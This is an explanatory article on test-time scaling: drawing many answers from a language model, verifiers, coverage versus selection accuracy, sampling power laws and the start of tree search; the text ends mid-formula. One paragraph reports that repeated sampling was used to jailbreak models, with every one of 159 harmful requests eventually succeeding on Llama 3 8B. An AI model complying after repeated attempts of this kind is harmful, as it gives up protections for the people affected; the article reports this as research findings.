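# Tree search over sampled language-model answers: why choosing the right one is computationally expensive

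## Drawing several answers from a language model and choosing one

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. Researchers use this variability to get more right answers from a model without retraining it. The system draws many answers, or grows a branching tree of partial ones, and then returns a single answer. Researchers call this test-time scaling, and they call the computation it uses test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. A candidate is a complete answer together with the reasoning that leads to it.

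A hundred sampled answers to a hard maths problem may well include a correct one, but it isn't labelled as correct, and the user wants a single answer. The system has to evaluate the candidates and choose one. This evaluation also takes computation, and it fails often enough that many systems generate a correct answer but return a wrong one.

### Tokens, temperature and reasoning steps

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. As a rough rule, 100 tokens make about 75 English words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a model that, after "So long and thanks for", gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means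 picking the next token at random according to these probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends.

The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. The model's raw output for token $i$ is a number $z_i$, the logit, and the software divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before turning the logits into probabilities, as the programming site Real Python explains:

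$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the four probabilities above are the values at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ "all" rises to 0.58 and "that" falls to 0.02. At $T=2$ they move to 0.35 and 0.15, so the unlikely word turns up about one time in seven. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token. A non-zero temperature is what makes it worthwhile to ask many times, because one different token early on can send the whole solution down another path. (Some current reasoning models reject any temperature but the default.)

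Temperature 0 should give the same text every time, but in practice it doesn't. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add numbers of very different size, so the order of addition changes the last digits, and that order depends on how many other requests the server processes in the same batch. When the software kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. The differences that rounding causes are probably too slight to be much use as a source of candidate answers.

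Tree search and some methods for checking answers work on the individual reasoning steps of a candidate answer. There is no agreed definition of a step. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the definitions in use and adopts the most common, which treats the text between one blank line and the next as a step. This definition is easy to apply, but it follows the layout of the text rather than its logic, so a step may be one line of algebra or a whole paragraph in which the model reconsiders its earlier work.

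In the same experiments, Belkhiter and colleagues stopped open-weight reasoning models after every step and asked for their current best answer. In the solutions that ended correctly, the models had already reached the right answer after about a third of the steps, on average. Steps of verification and conclusion were rare before that point and common after it. A single candidate from a reasoning model therefore already contains a good deal of checking, which makes it longer and increases the computation needed to generate it.

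### What can serve as a verifier

A verifier is anything that scores a candidate answer, or that accepts or rejects it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that takes a question and a response and returns a number. How reliable that number is depends heavily on the kind of verifier that produced it.

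A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every inference in a formal proof follows. This is the strongest guarantee available, but it covers only the formal statement. If someone has mistranslated the original question into Lean, the proof is still valid but the answer may be wrong. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also point out that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof.

Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They check only the behaviour they test, a limit that Emadi (2026) compares with the guarantee of a proof checker in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*. This limit matters most when a model also has to write the tests. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that right and wrong programs often behave identically on model-written tests. When they do, no rule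 that uses only the test results can tell them apart.

Most questions come with no formal statement or tests, so developers fall back on language models to check answers. A reward model is a language model further trained to output a score. An outcome reward model gives one score to the finished answer, and its training data are easy to produce because an answer key is enough to label thousands of sampled solutions. A process reward model scores every step, so it needs a label for every step, and people are slow to produce these. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to have a model continue from the step a fixed number of times and count the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. A wrong step can still be labelled correct this way, because the label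 only records that the solution could be rescued from that point.

The alternative that needs no training is to use a model as a judge, prompting an ordinary model with the question and a candidate answer and asking whether the answer is right. Venktesh V and colleagues report that this often does worse on reasoning benchmarks than a model trained for the job. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list systematic biases in such judges, including a preference for their own outputs and sensitivity to the order in which answers appear.

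Within each of these kinds, checking models differ in how much they write. A discriminative verifier reads the candidate once and outputs a score. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning can be as long as the candidate.

Majority voting selects the most frequent final answer, without a separate checker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats voting as a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution, which assumes that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it is of little direct use for proofs or essays, where hardly any two candidates match.

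### Where generate-then-select came from

The method in its present form goes back to a 2021 OpenAI paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, which later work usually builds on. Nichols and colleagues had already ranked sampled text in 2020 for a storytelling system, using human preferences as the training signal, and Shen and colleagues applied a similar idea to maths word problems at about the same time as OpenAI. Cobbe and colleagues collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They found that even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did poorly on them, because one slip early in a solution usually ruined the rest.

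Their procedure ran as follows:

1. Train a generator briefly on the 7,500 training problems. Longer training made its samples too alike.
2. Draw 100 solutions from it for every training problem and label each one right or wrong by its final answer alone.
3. Train a separate verifier on those labels to predict the chance that a solution is correct.
4. For a new problem, draw 100 solutions at temperature 0.7 and return the one with the highest score.

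With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model plus verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier improved performance by roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Today's models are far beyond grade-school arithmetic, so that figure is of historical interest, but two other findings remain relevant.

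Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell. They took this to mean that a longer search eventually turns up wrong solutions that happen to score very high. Letting several of the top-scoring candidates vote on the final answer also helped. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top thirty of 3,200. Wang and colleagues then used voting on its own in a method called self-consistency, where all the samples vote.

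### Coverage, selection and how success splits

Three measurements recur throughout this literature. Single-sample accuracy, usually written pass@1, is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Coverage, usually written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ candidates is correct. Selection accuracy is the share of problems for which the answer the system returns is correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call it "success rate", and Emadi calls it "returned-answer accuracy".

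Computing coverage requires an answer key, so coverage is the score a system could get with a perfect verifier. A system that must pick from its own candidates can score no higher than its coverage. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between coverage and selection accuracy the generation-verification gap.

For a single problem, the chance of success splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{it is chosen} \mid \text{it exists})$$

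Emadi writes this as $A = C \times r$, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) starts from the same identity. The identity holds by definition, whether or not the candidates are independent. Emadi calls $r$ "conditional selection accuracy", which is easy to confuse with selection accuracy, $A$. If the $N$ candidates are independent and each is correct with probability $p$, coverage is $C = 1-(1-p)^N$.

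Emadi gives an example of why the selector's accuracy $r$ deserves as much attention as the coverage $C$. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability $p = 0.2$. Ten candidates give a coverage of 0.893, and with a selector that finds a correct candidate 65% of the time when there is one, the system succeeds with probability 0.580. Six candidates give a coverage of only 0.738, but a selector that is right 95% of the time raises the probability of success to 0.701.

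Multiplying average coverage by average $r$ can give the wrong average success rate. Suppose an easy problem has $C=1$ and $r=0.9$, and a hard one has $C=0.2$ and $r=0.1$. Average coverage is 0.6 and average $r$ is 0.5, so their product is 0.30, but the true average success is $(0.90+0.02)/2 = 0.46$. The product is too low because selection is easier on problems where coverage is high. Dividing overall success by overall coverage gives an $r$ that fits the formula, about 0.77 here, but that value mostly reflects the easy problem.

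The split also assumes that the system returns one of its candidates unchanged. A system that reads its candidates and then writes a new answer can succeed even when none of them was right. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) makes this distinction and calls methods that only rank an existing set "selection-only".

When a selection-only system fails, $C$ and $r$ show whether a right candidate was missing or was present but not chosen. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* divides the second case further. The checks may fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, which better checks would fix. Or they may separate them but the selection rule may not use that information, which a better rule would fix. If no candidate was right, the only remedy is to generate better candidates or more of them.

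### Five answers to one question

Suppose a model answers a maths question five times, giving 12, 12, 12, 15 and 18, and the correct answer is 15. The problem is solved in terms of coverage because one candidate is correct, but it is a failure in terms of selection accuracy because majority voting chooses 12. For this set of answers, $C$ is 1 and $r$ is 0. Picking a candidate at random would do better, with a one in five chance of being right.

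Drawing more samples makes voting less accurate when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model's long-run frequencies match the sample, 12 comes up 60% of the time and the other two answers 20% each. With twenty samples, the chance that at least one gives the correct answer, 15, is 98.8%, but the chance that 15 wins the vote is negligible. Voting converges on 12, a mistake that many of the model's reasoning paths share.

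A good enough verifier can select the correct answer, 15. If a reward model scores the three 12s at 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58, the 15 at 0.69 and the 18 at 0.30, it ranks the 15 above three of the four wrong candidates. But best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring candidate, still returns 12, because one of the 12s scored higher than the 15. If the verifier only accepts or rejects candidates, and it accepts the 15 and one of the 12s, the system has to choose between them at random and has a 50% chance of being right.

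*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measured real cases like this example. On problems where only one candidate was right, taking the top-scored candidate succeeded 14.76% of the time and voting 4.87%. With two right candidates, the figures were 26.59% and 13.53%. With three or more, voting led by about eight percentage points. Voting therefore does well when right answers are common in the pool and badly when they're scarce, which is where drawing many samples was supposed to help most.

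### Units of cost

Papers count cost in at least five units, and a method that looks cheap in one can look expensive in another.

Tokens are the most common measure of how much computation a search uses. OpenAI bills the hidden reasoning tokens of its reasoning models as output, so a one-line answer may have used thousands of tokens, and a request for several completions is charged for all of them. FLOPs, or floating-point operations, count the hardware's arithmetic, which for a given number of tokens grows with the size of the model. Verifier calls count how often the checker runs. Scoring $N$ candidates once each takes $N$ calls, and asking a judge five times about each takes $5N$. Seconds measure how long someone waits for the answer. A hundred independent candidates can run at the same time if there's enough hardware, but a hundred successive revisions of one answer must run one after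 another. Dollars measure what the operator pays.

Emadi stresses that converting between these units takes assumptions about hardware, prices and how fully the machines are in use. Iyengar makes such assumptions explicit by measuring the resources a sample uses as the number of output tokens times the model's parameter count raised to a power $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=1$ approximates computation, 0.7 approximates the prices that vendors charge, 0.5 approximates waiting time when large models run on more chips, and 0 is a flat price per token. For answers of equal length, a 70-billion-parameter model then uses 8.75 times as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter one, costs about 4.6 times as much and takes about 3 times as long. Iyengar also counts a judge call as one generation and a test run as zero, which is reasonable for small programs but would not be for a test suite that takes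 an hour.

None of these per-question figures includes the work of building the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues first had to sample and label 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, 750,000 in all.

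## How many samples it takes to get one right answer

If each attempt at a question is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then one attempt fails with probability $1-p$ and all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. Coverage for that question is therefore

$$C = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Solving for $N$ gives the number of samples that reaches a chosen coverage:

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

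If each sample has a small probability $p$ of being right, it takes about $3/p$ samples to have a 95% chance of at least one right answer, because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. When $p$ is 1%, the exact figure is 299.

| Chance that one sample is right | Samples for 50% coverage | Samples for 95% | Samples for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
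| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If each sample has probability $p$ of being right, it takes $1/p$ samples on average to get the first right answer, so a question that the model gets right a tenth as often takes ten times as many samples. When $p$ is 1%, the average is 100 samples, but a system that draws exactly 100 still has a 37% chance of having no right answer.

The value of $p$ depends on the setup as well as on the question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. GPT-5 solved 25% of the problems under the usual limit of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with ten times that limit (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 2025). It had hit the lower limit on only 3% of the problems, so some of the gain is probably due to chance. In 2026, after one of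 its models disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded on that problem with different amounts of test-time compute.

### Why the average over problems grows more slowly

Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem 27% of the time on a set of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition-style school maths. Iyengar calculated this rate from 10,000 samples per problem. Putting $p=0.27$ and $N=10$ into the formula gives a coverage of 96%, but the measured coverage at ten samples is 61%.

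The formula fails here because the problems differ so much in difficulty. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so even ten attempts at one of them rarely produce a correct answer. On the easy problems, two or three of the ten attempts would have been enough.

Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into the formula $1-(1-p)^N$ overestimates coverage for every $N$ above one, unless all the problems are equally hard. For example, if a model solves one problem 54% of the time and another never, its average success rate is 27%. Ten samples will almost certainly solve the first problem but not the second, so coverage is 50%, and it stays there however many more samples the system draws. In general, $(1-p)^N$ is a convex function of $p$ (its graph bends upwards), so the average failure rate over a mixed set of problems is at least as high as the failure rate at the average $p$.

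### The Large Language Monkeys experiments

The best-known measurements of coverage come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, whose title refers to the monkeys that eventually type out Shakespeare. They gave models the same prompt over and over, with no feedback between attempts, and drew 10,000 samples for each problem. Their benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH, a set of formal proofs in Lean called MiniF2F, and the programming contest problems of CodeContests. (On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues where a single attempt is long, they stopped at 250 samples, which raised coverage from 15.9% to 56%.)

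From one large batch of samples they estimated coverage at every smaller number of samples. If $s_i$ of the $N$ samples on problem $i$ are right, and there are $P$ problems, the estimate for $k$ samples is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(1-\frac{\binom{N-s_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)$$

The estimate of pass@$k$ is one minus the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no right answer. With ten samples, two of them right, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is $1-56/120$, or 53%. A simpler method estimates $p$, the chance that a single sample is right, as 0.2 and computes $1-0.8^3$, which gives 49%. This method's estimates are too low on average.

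Coverage rose steeply on most tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 82.9% on MATH at 100 samples to 98.44%, or 126 of 128 problems, at 10,000. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved CodeContests problems 0.02% of the time with one sample, but solved 7.1% of them, or ten of 140, with 10,000. Pythia-160M, tiny even by 2024 standards, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. On all five benchmarks, the weaker models beat GPT-4o's single-attempt score when sampled often enough. Only the Pythia family on CodeContests gained nothing. Its eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, produced no correct program in 10,000 tries per problem. Brown and colleagues guessed that the models' training data had contained too little code.

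These figures apply only with a perfect verifier. When Brown and colleagues used voting or a reward model to choose the answer on the maths problems, accuracy stopped rising after about 100 samples.

For most tasks and models they could describe the growth of coverage $c$ with the number of samples $k$ by a simple curve:

$$c \approx \exp(a\,k^b)$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to the data. Taking logarithms gives $-\ln c \approx -a\,k^b$, so each tenfold increase in samples should divide $-\ln c$ by the same factor. Llama-3-8B-Instruct follows this pattern closely on MATH. Its coverage is 27%, 61% and 82.9% at 1, 10 and 100 samples, so $-\ln c$ is 1.31, 0.49 and 0.19. Each step divides $-\ln c$ by about 2.6, so $b$ is about $-0.42$. At that rate, coverage at 10,000 samples would be 97.3%, compared with the 98.4% that Brown and colleagues measured. The formula fits other curves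 less well, and the same model's results on the Lean proofs clearly deviate from it.

In experiments, when coverage (the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct) is plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples, the curves for models of one family on one task have nearly the same shape and differ mainly by a sideways shift. Raising coverage from one level to another therefore takes roughly the same multiple of samples for a weak model as for a strong one in the same family, though the weak model needs more samples to reach any given level.

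### Where the power law comes from

The fitted power law is consistent with the formula for one problem because it describes an average over many problems. On a single problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially, by a constant factor with every extra sample. Under a power law it falls far more slowly, by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in samples. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, plotted each problem separately for the Pythia models on MATH and found exponential decline on every one, while the average over the same problems followed a power law.

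Their explanation is that the average depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains. Let $f(p)$ describe how success rates are spread across the problems. The average failure rate after $k$ samples is

$$1-c = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

After 1,000 samples, problems with $p$ well above 1/1,000 are nearly all solved, so what remains comes from problems with $p$ around 1/1,000 or lower. For those, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$. If $f(p)$ behaves like $A\,p^{\beta-1}$ near zero, the integral becomes

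$$1-c \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-kp}A\,p^{\beta-1}\,dp = A\,\Gamma(\beta)\,k^{-\beta}$$

where $\Gamma(\beta)$, the gamma function, is just a constant once $\beta$ is fixed. When coverage is close to 1, $-\ln c$ is almost equal to $1-c$, so this is the same law that Brown and colleagues fitted, with $\beta=-b$. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: coverage follows a power law only if the success rates have this shape near zero.

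In the simplest case, a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $\beta$ is 1, and the share of problems still unsolved after $k$ samples is exactly $1/(k+1)$, so 9 samples leave 10% unsolved and 99 leave 1%. When $\beta$ is less than 1, more problems have success rates near zero, and the unsolved share falls more slowly. With the exponent of 0.42 from the MATH figures above, taking ten times as many samples leaves about 40% of the remaining problems unsolved, compared with 10% for an even spread.

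The account also explains an exception. Other researchers had used repeated sampling to jailbreak models, or get them to comply with harmful requests they normally refuse, and had found power laws for most models. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the attack's success rate climbed faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that all 159 requests had worked on that model within the sampling budget, so it had no group of very resistant requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

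The power law assumes that every problem has some chance of success. If the model cannot solve a tenth of the problems at all, coverage levels off at 90%, whatever curve fitted the earlier points. A batch of samples can't settle whether such problems exist, because 10,000 failures don't distinguish an impossible problem from one with a success rate of one in a million.

### Forecasting coverage from a few samples

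Drawing 10,000 samples per problem takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to predict coverage from a small pilot. The estimator that Brown and colleagues used needs at least $k$ samples on each problem to estimate pass@$k$, so predicting coverage for more samples than the pilot drew requires extrapolation.

The usual extrapolation fits a straight line to $\ln(-\ln c)$ against $\ln k$. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) described several problems with this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. Both violate the assumptions of ordinary regression. A more serious problem is that the power law only holds at large $k$. At small $k$, another term that shrinks faster can dominate, and a line fitted there has the wrong slope for large $k$.

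Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how difficulty varies across problems. They assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes most likely. They then compute the expected coverage at any $k$ from the fitted distribution. The method can handle a problem with zero successes in 20 tries because it allows for a success rate that is small but above zero. They also shift samples from easy problems to hard ones, because whether a problem's success rate is 25% or 75% makes almost no difference to coverage at 1,000 samples. Their forecasts matched or beat the earlier methods for every model and budget they tried, when checked against 10,000 samples per problem.

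Iyengar got a different result. From a pilot of 32 samples per problem, he predicted coverage on MATH and CodeContests out to 8,192 samples, 256 times the pilot size. The power law's predictions were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and those of a beta distribution fitted in much the same way were off by 3.3. The gap is small, and the two papers used different datasets and fitted the curves differently, so it seems unsettled which method is better for predicting coverage alone. Both may be accurate enough for planning.

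### When a small model beats a large one

A small model is cheaper per sample, so the same computation buys more attempts. Suppose one sample from the large model costs as much as $r$ samples from the small one. On a single question the small model gives better coverage for the same money when

$$(1-p_{\text{small}})^r < 1-p_{\text{large}}$$

When successes are rare, this comes to $p_{\text{small}} > p_{\text{large}}/r$. For a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, the ratio of parameters is $r=8.75$. If the large model solves a question 40% of the time, the small one needs to solve it only about 6% of the time to do as well.

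Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against FLOPs and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than Llama-3-70B-Instruct at every compute budget on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean proofs. On CodeContests, the 70B model almost always had higher coverage for the same FLOPs. Judging by the inequality, the small model's success rate on hard programming problems probably falls to less than a tenth of the large one's, which is too low for its smaller computation per sample to make up for. The ratio of computation per sample between the two models also varies with the length of the answers. Iyengar found that one 70B sample takes as much computation as 7.8 samples from the 8B model on MATH and 10.7 on CodeContests.

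The best choice can also change with the budget. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, compared models of different sizes in the Pythia family on GSM8K. They measured selection accuracy rather than coverage, choosing each answer by a vote weighted with reward-model scores. Small models were best at low budgets, and larger ones took over once the small ones had stopped improving. A regression on their results puts the best model size for a budget of $F$ FLOPs per question at

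$$\log_{10} F = 1.19\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + 2.03$$

By this formula, a model ten times larger becomes the right choice when the budget is about fifteen times larger. Wu and colleagues also found that Llemma-7B, a model specialised for maths, needed about half the FLOPs of Llemma-34B for similar accuracy, and that the larger model overtook it only after the smaller one drew 128 samples. They argue that real deployments rarely draw that many.

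FLOP counts probably make drawing many low-compute samples look less efficient than it is. Brown and colleagues note that when thousands of samples share a prompt, the server can process the prompt once and run the samples in large batches, which keeps the hardware busier than ordinary chat traffic does. A system that draws only a few samples saves less.

### Why a second model adds little

If one model is stuck on a third of the problems, sampling from a different model helps less than one would expect, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the 128 MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80, and that both models solve 38 of those problems less than 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, the best mixture of the two would add 5 percentage points of coverage, but it added only 1.6. Other pairs on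 MATH and CodeContests had correlations between 0.67 and 0.96, and assuming independence overstated the gain from mixing by up to about 7 points.

A second model is worth including if it does better on the problems that the first still fails, whatever its average accuracy. Suppose a system can draw 20 samples. Model A solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 2% of the time, so 20 samples from A almost certainly solve the easy problem and have a 33% chance of solving the hard one. Model B is much weaker on average, solving each problem 10% of the time. Replacing ten of A's samples with ten of B's still raises the chance of solving the hard problem to 72%, and the easy one remains almost certain to be solved. If B instead solved the easy problem 30% of the time and the hard one 2%, its average accuracy would be higher than before, but the swap would gain nothing.

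Iyengar states the condition exactly for a perfect verifier and samples of equal cost. Adding some samples from B to a budget of $N$ samples from A raises coverage if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\ln(1-p_B)\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[w\ln(1-p_A)\big],\qquad w=(1-p_A)^N$$

The average is over problems, and each problem's weight $w$ is the chance that A alone still has produced no right answer after $N$ samples, so problems that A solves easily get almost no weight.

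The same overlap appears among much stronger systems built by many different teams. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, and Iyengar collected the results of 175 systems submitted to it. Of the 500 issues, 26 were solved by none of the systems and 67 by fewer than 5% of them. Iyengar then treated each system as one attempt and fitted a power law to a random sample of them. In every configuration he tried, the forecast for the full pool was too high, by between 0.5 and 3.6 points, because the curve keeps rising towards 100% and the pool's results do not.

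### Lucky guesses

On some benchmarks a model can reach the right final answer without solving the problem. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so 1,000 attempts can easily include the right one by luck. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) listed the most common answers in the MATH training set, in order of frequency, and gave the same list as the answer to every test question. With the same number of attempts, the list solved more problems than any of the Pythia models. Pythia-160M's rise from 0.27% to 57% is therefore very weak evidence of hidden mathematical ability.

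For the strongest model they tested on MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 1,000 samples gave a coverage of 97%, and the list alone gave 73% with 1,000 guesses. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list gave 91%. A large part of what looked like the benefit of heavy sampling was therefore available for a hundredth of the computation. Yona and colleagues suggest rescaling coverage to show the gain over guessing:

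$$\frac{C_{\text{model}}-C_{\text{guess}}}{1-C_{\text{guess}}}$$

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct this gives 0.89 with all 1,000 samples and 0.67 with ten samples plus guesses. For the Pythia models it is negative.

They also read ten Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the correct answer and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model reached the correct answer of 5 miles by incorrectly solving "10 = 4x" as x = 5. Such solutions matter for training as well as measurement, because some training methods reward a whole solution whenever its final answer matches the key.

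The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the list never repeats an answer, while a model's 1,000 samples may contain only a few dozen different ones. There is also evidence that better models usually reach correct answers through valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues graded 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that matched the GSM8K key, including ones to problems that the model rarely got right, and found that over 90% followed valid steps. GSM8K is easier than MATH, though, and that check doesn't show how the model reached its rarest correct answers on MATH, which raise coverage from 83% to 98%.

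Grading the samples revealed an error in GSM8K's answer key. One question asks how much a man lost on average over three horse races. The right answer is $3.50, but the key lists $3. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts, so it was counted as failing the problem, while the 8B model answered $3 at least three times and was counted as solving it.

Lucky guesses are less likely to succeed on coding problems, but they still can when the tests are faulty. Brown and colleagues ran the known correct solutions to 122 CodeContests problems through the benchmark's own tests, and at least one correct solution failed on 35 of the problems. Some tests accept only one of several valid outputs, and others use inputs that the problem statement rules out. On such problems, extra samples help partly by giving the model more chances to match the quirks of the tests.

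### Coverage when guessing does not work

FrontierMath answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so a guess has almost no chance of being right. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in the benchmark's first three tiers. Coverage rose from 29% with one run to 46% with all 32, but successive doublings of the number of runs added only 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, saw a steady gain per doubling over much of their range. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's coverage would level off below 50%.

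Epoch AI picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran the model on each another 100 times. All 1,000 attempts failed. By the $3/p$ rule, a hundred failures in a row make it unlikely that a problem's success rate is above about 3%, but the model might still solve it at a much lower rate. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right is one in 1,024, and the model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

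Pooling other models helped here too, but the models again solved many of the same problems. Epoch AI combined the GPT-5 runs with 95 runs of several developers' models, and together they solved 165 problems, or 57%. Of those, 140 were solved by at least two of the six groups of runs, and the 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other run did. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that nothing else did, probably because it was the only system in the pool that could search the web, and some of the problems draw on obscure results. Epoch AI roughly guessed that all these models together would solve under 70% of the problems even with unlimited runs.

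That limit applied to 2025 models. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the same three tiers of a later version of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

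## How tree search builds candidate reasoning paths

In the earlier ten-step problem, a model gets each step right half the time. If it can't recover from a wrong step, independent attempts succeed once in 1,024 tries on average. At 100 tokens per step, finding a right answer this way takes about a million tokens on average. With a perfect checker for individual steps, the system could sample one step at a time and resample any that were wrong. Each step would take two tries on average, so a right answer would take about 20 sampled steps, or 2,000 tokens, and 20 checks.

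No such checker exists for most questions. Tree search tries to get part of this saving with imperfect ones.

### The tree of partial answers

The root of the tree is the question. Every other node is a partial answer, meaning the question followed by the steps written so far, except for the leaves, which are finished answers. Each edge is one sampled step added to a partial answer.

If every node has six children and answers are ten steps long, the full tree has $6^{10}$ leaves, about 60 million. At 100 tokens a step, generating all 73 million nodes would take 7.3 billion tokens. The limit of six is arbitrary, since a model can continue a text in far more ways. In effect, a search algorithm chooses the few hundred nodes that the system will generate.

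Best-of-N can also be seen as a tree that branches only at the root. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another arrangement, in which every node is a complete answer and every edge is a rewrite of one answer into another. The search then looks for the best node instead of the best path.

### What counts as a step

Shorter steps make the tree deeper. For a 1,000-token answer, the tree is ten levels deep with 100-token steps and twenty levels deep with 50-token steps. At twenty levels, a full tree with six branches per node has 3.7 quadrillion leaves.

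Longer steps make the tree shallower but give each node more possible continuations. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) make this trade in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* by using sentences instead of single tokens. Wei and colleagues point out that finer steps let the scores guide the search more precisely but increase branching and computation. Shorter steps also require more scoring. A beam search that keeps four partial answers and samples six continuations of each generates 24 tokens for every token of the final answer, whatever the step length, but halving the step length doubles the number of scores.

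*Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that the usual rule of cutting the text at blank lines is less reliable when a model uses single line breaks. The paper cuts only at blank lines that come right after the end of a sentence, which works better for code and multi-line algebra. A language model can also insert the boundaries, but they then differ from run to run and the model sometimes alters the text. Belkhiter and colleagues describe a third option, prompting the generator to write special separators as it goes. This uses extra tokens and can cause mistakes, because the model wasn't trained to do it.

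There is some evidence that blank lines are good places to branch. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) cites an analysis of solutions to MATH problems in which about 90% of the uses of "Wait" and over 92% of the uses of "Alternatively" came straight after a blank line. These words usually mark a point where the model reconsiders or tries something else. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) found that branches started at random positions inside a step were much more alike than branches started at step boundaries. A search that branches in the middle of a sentence therefore uses compute on continuations that mostly repeat one another.

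### The value of a partial answer

To decide which nodes to extend, the search needs some measure of how promising each one is. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, give the standard definition. Let $r(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is a finished answer that is correct and has valid reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The value of a node is then

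$$v(s) = r(s) + \max_a v(s \oplus a)$$

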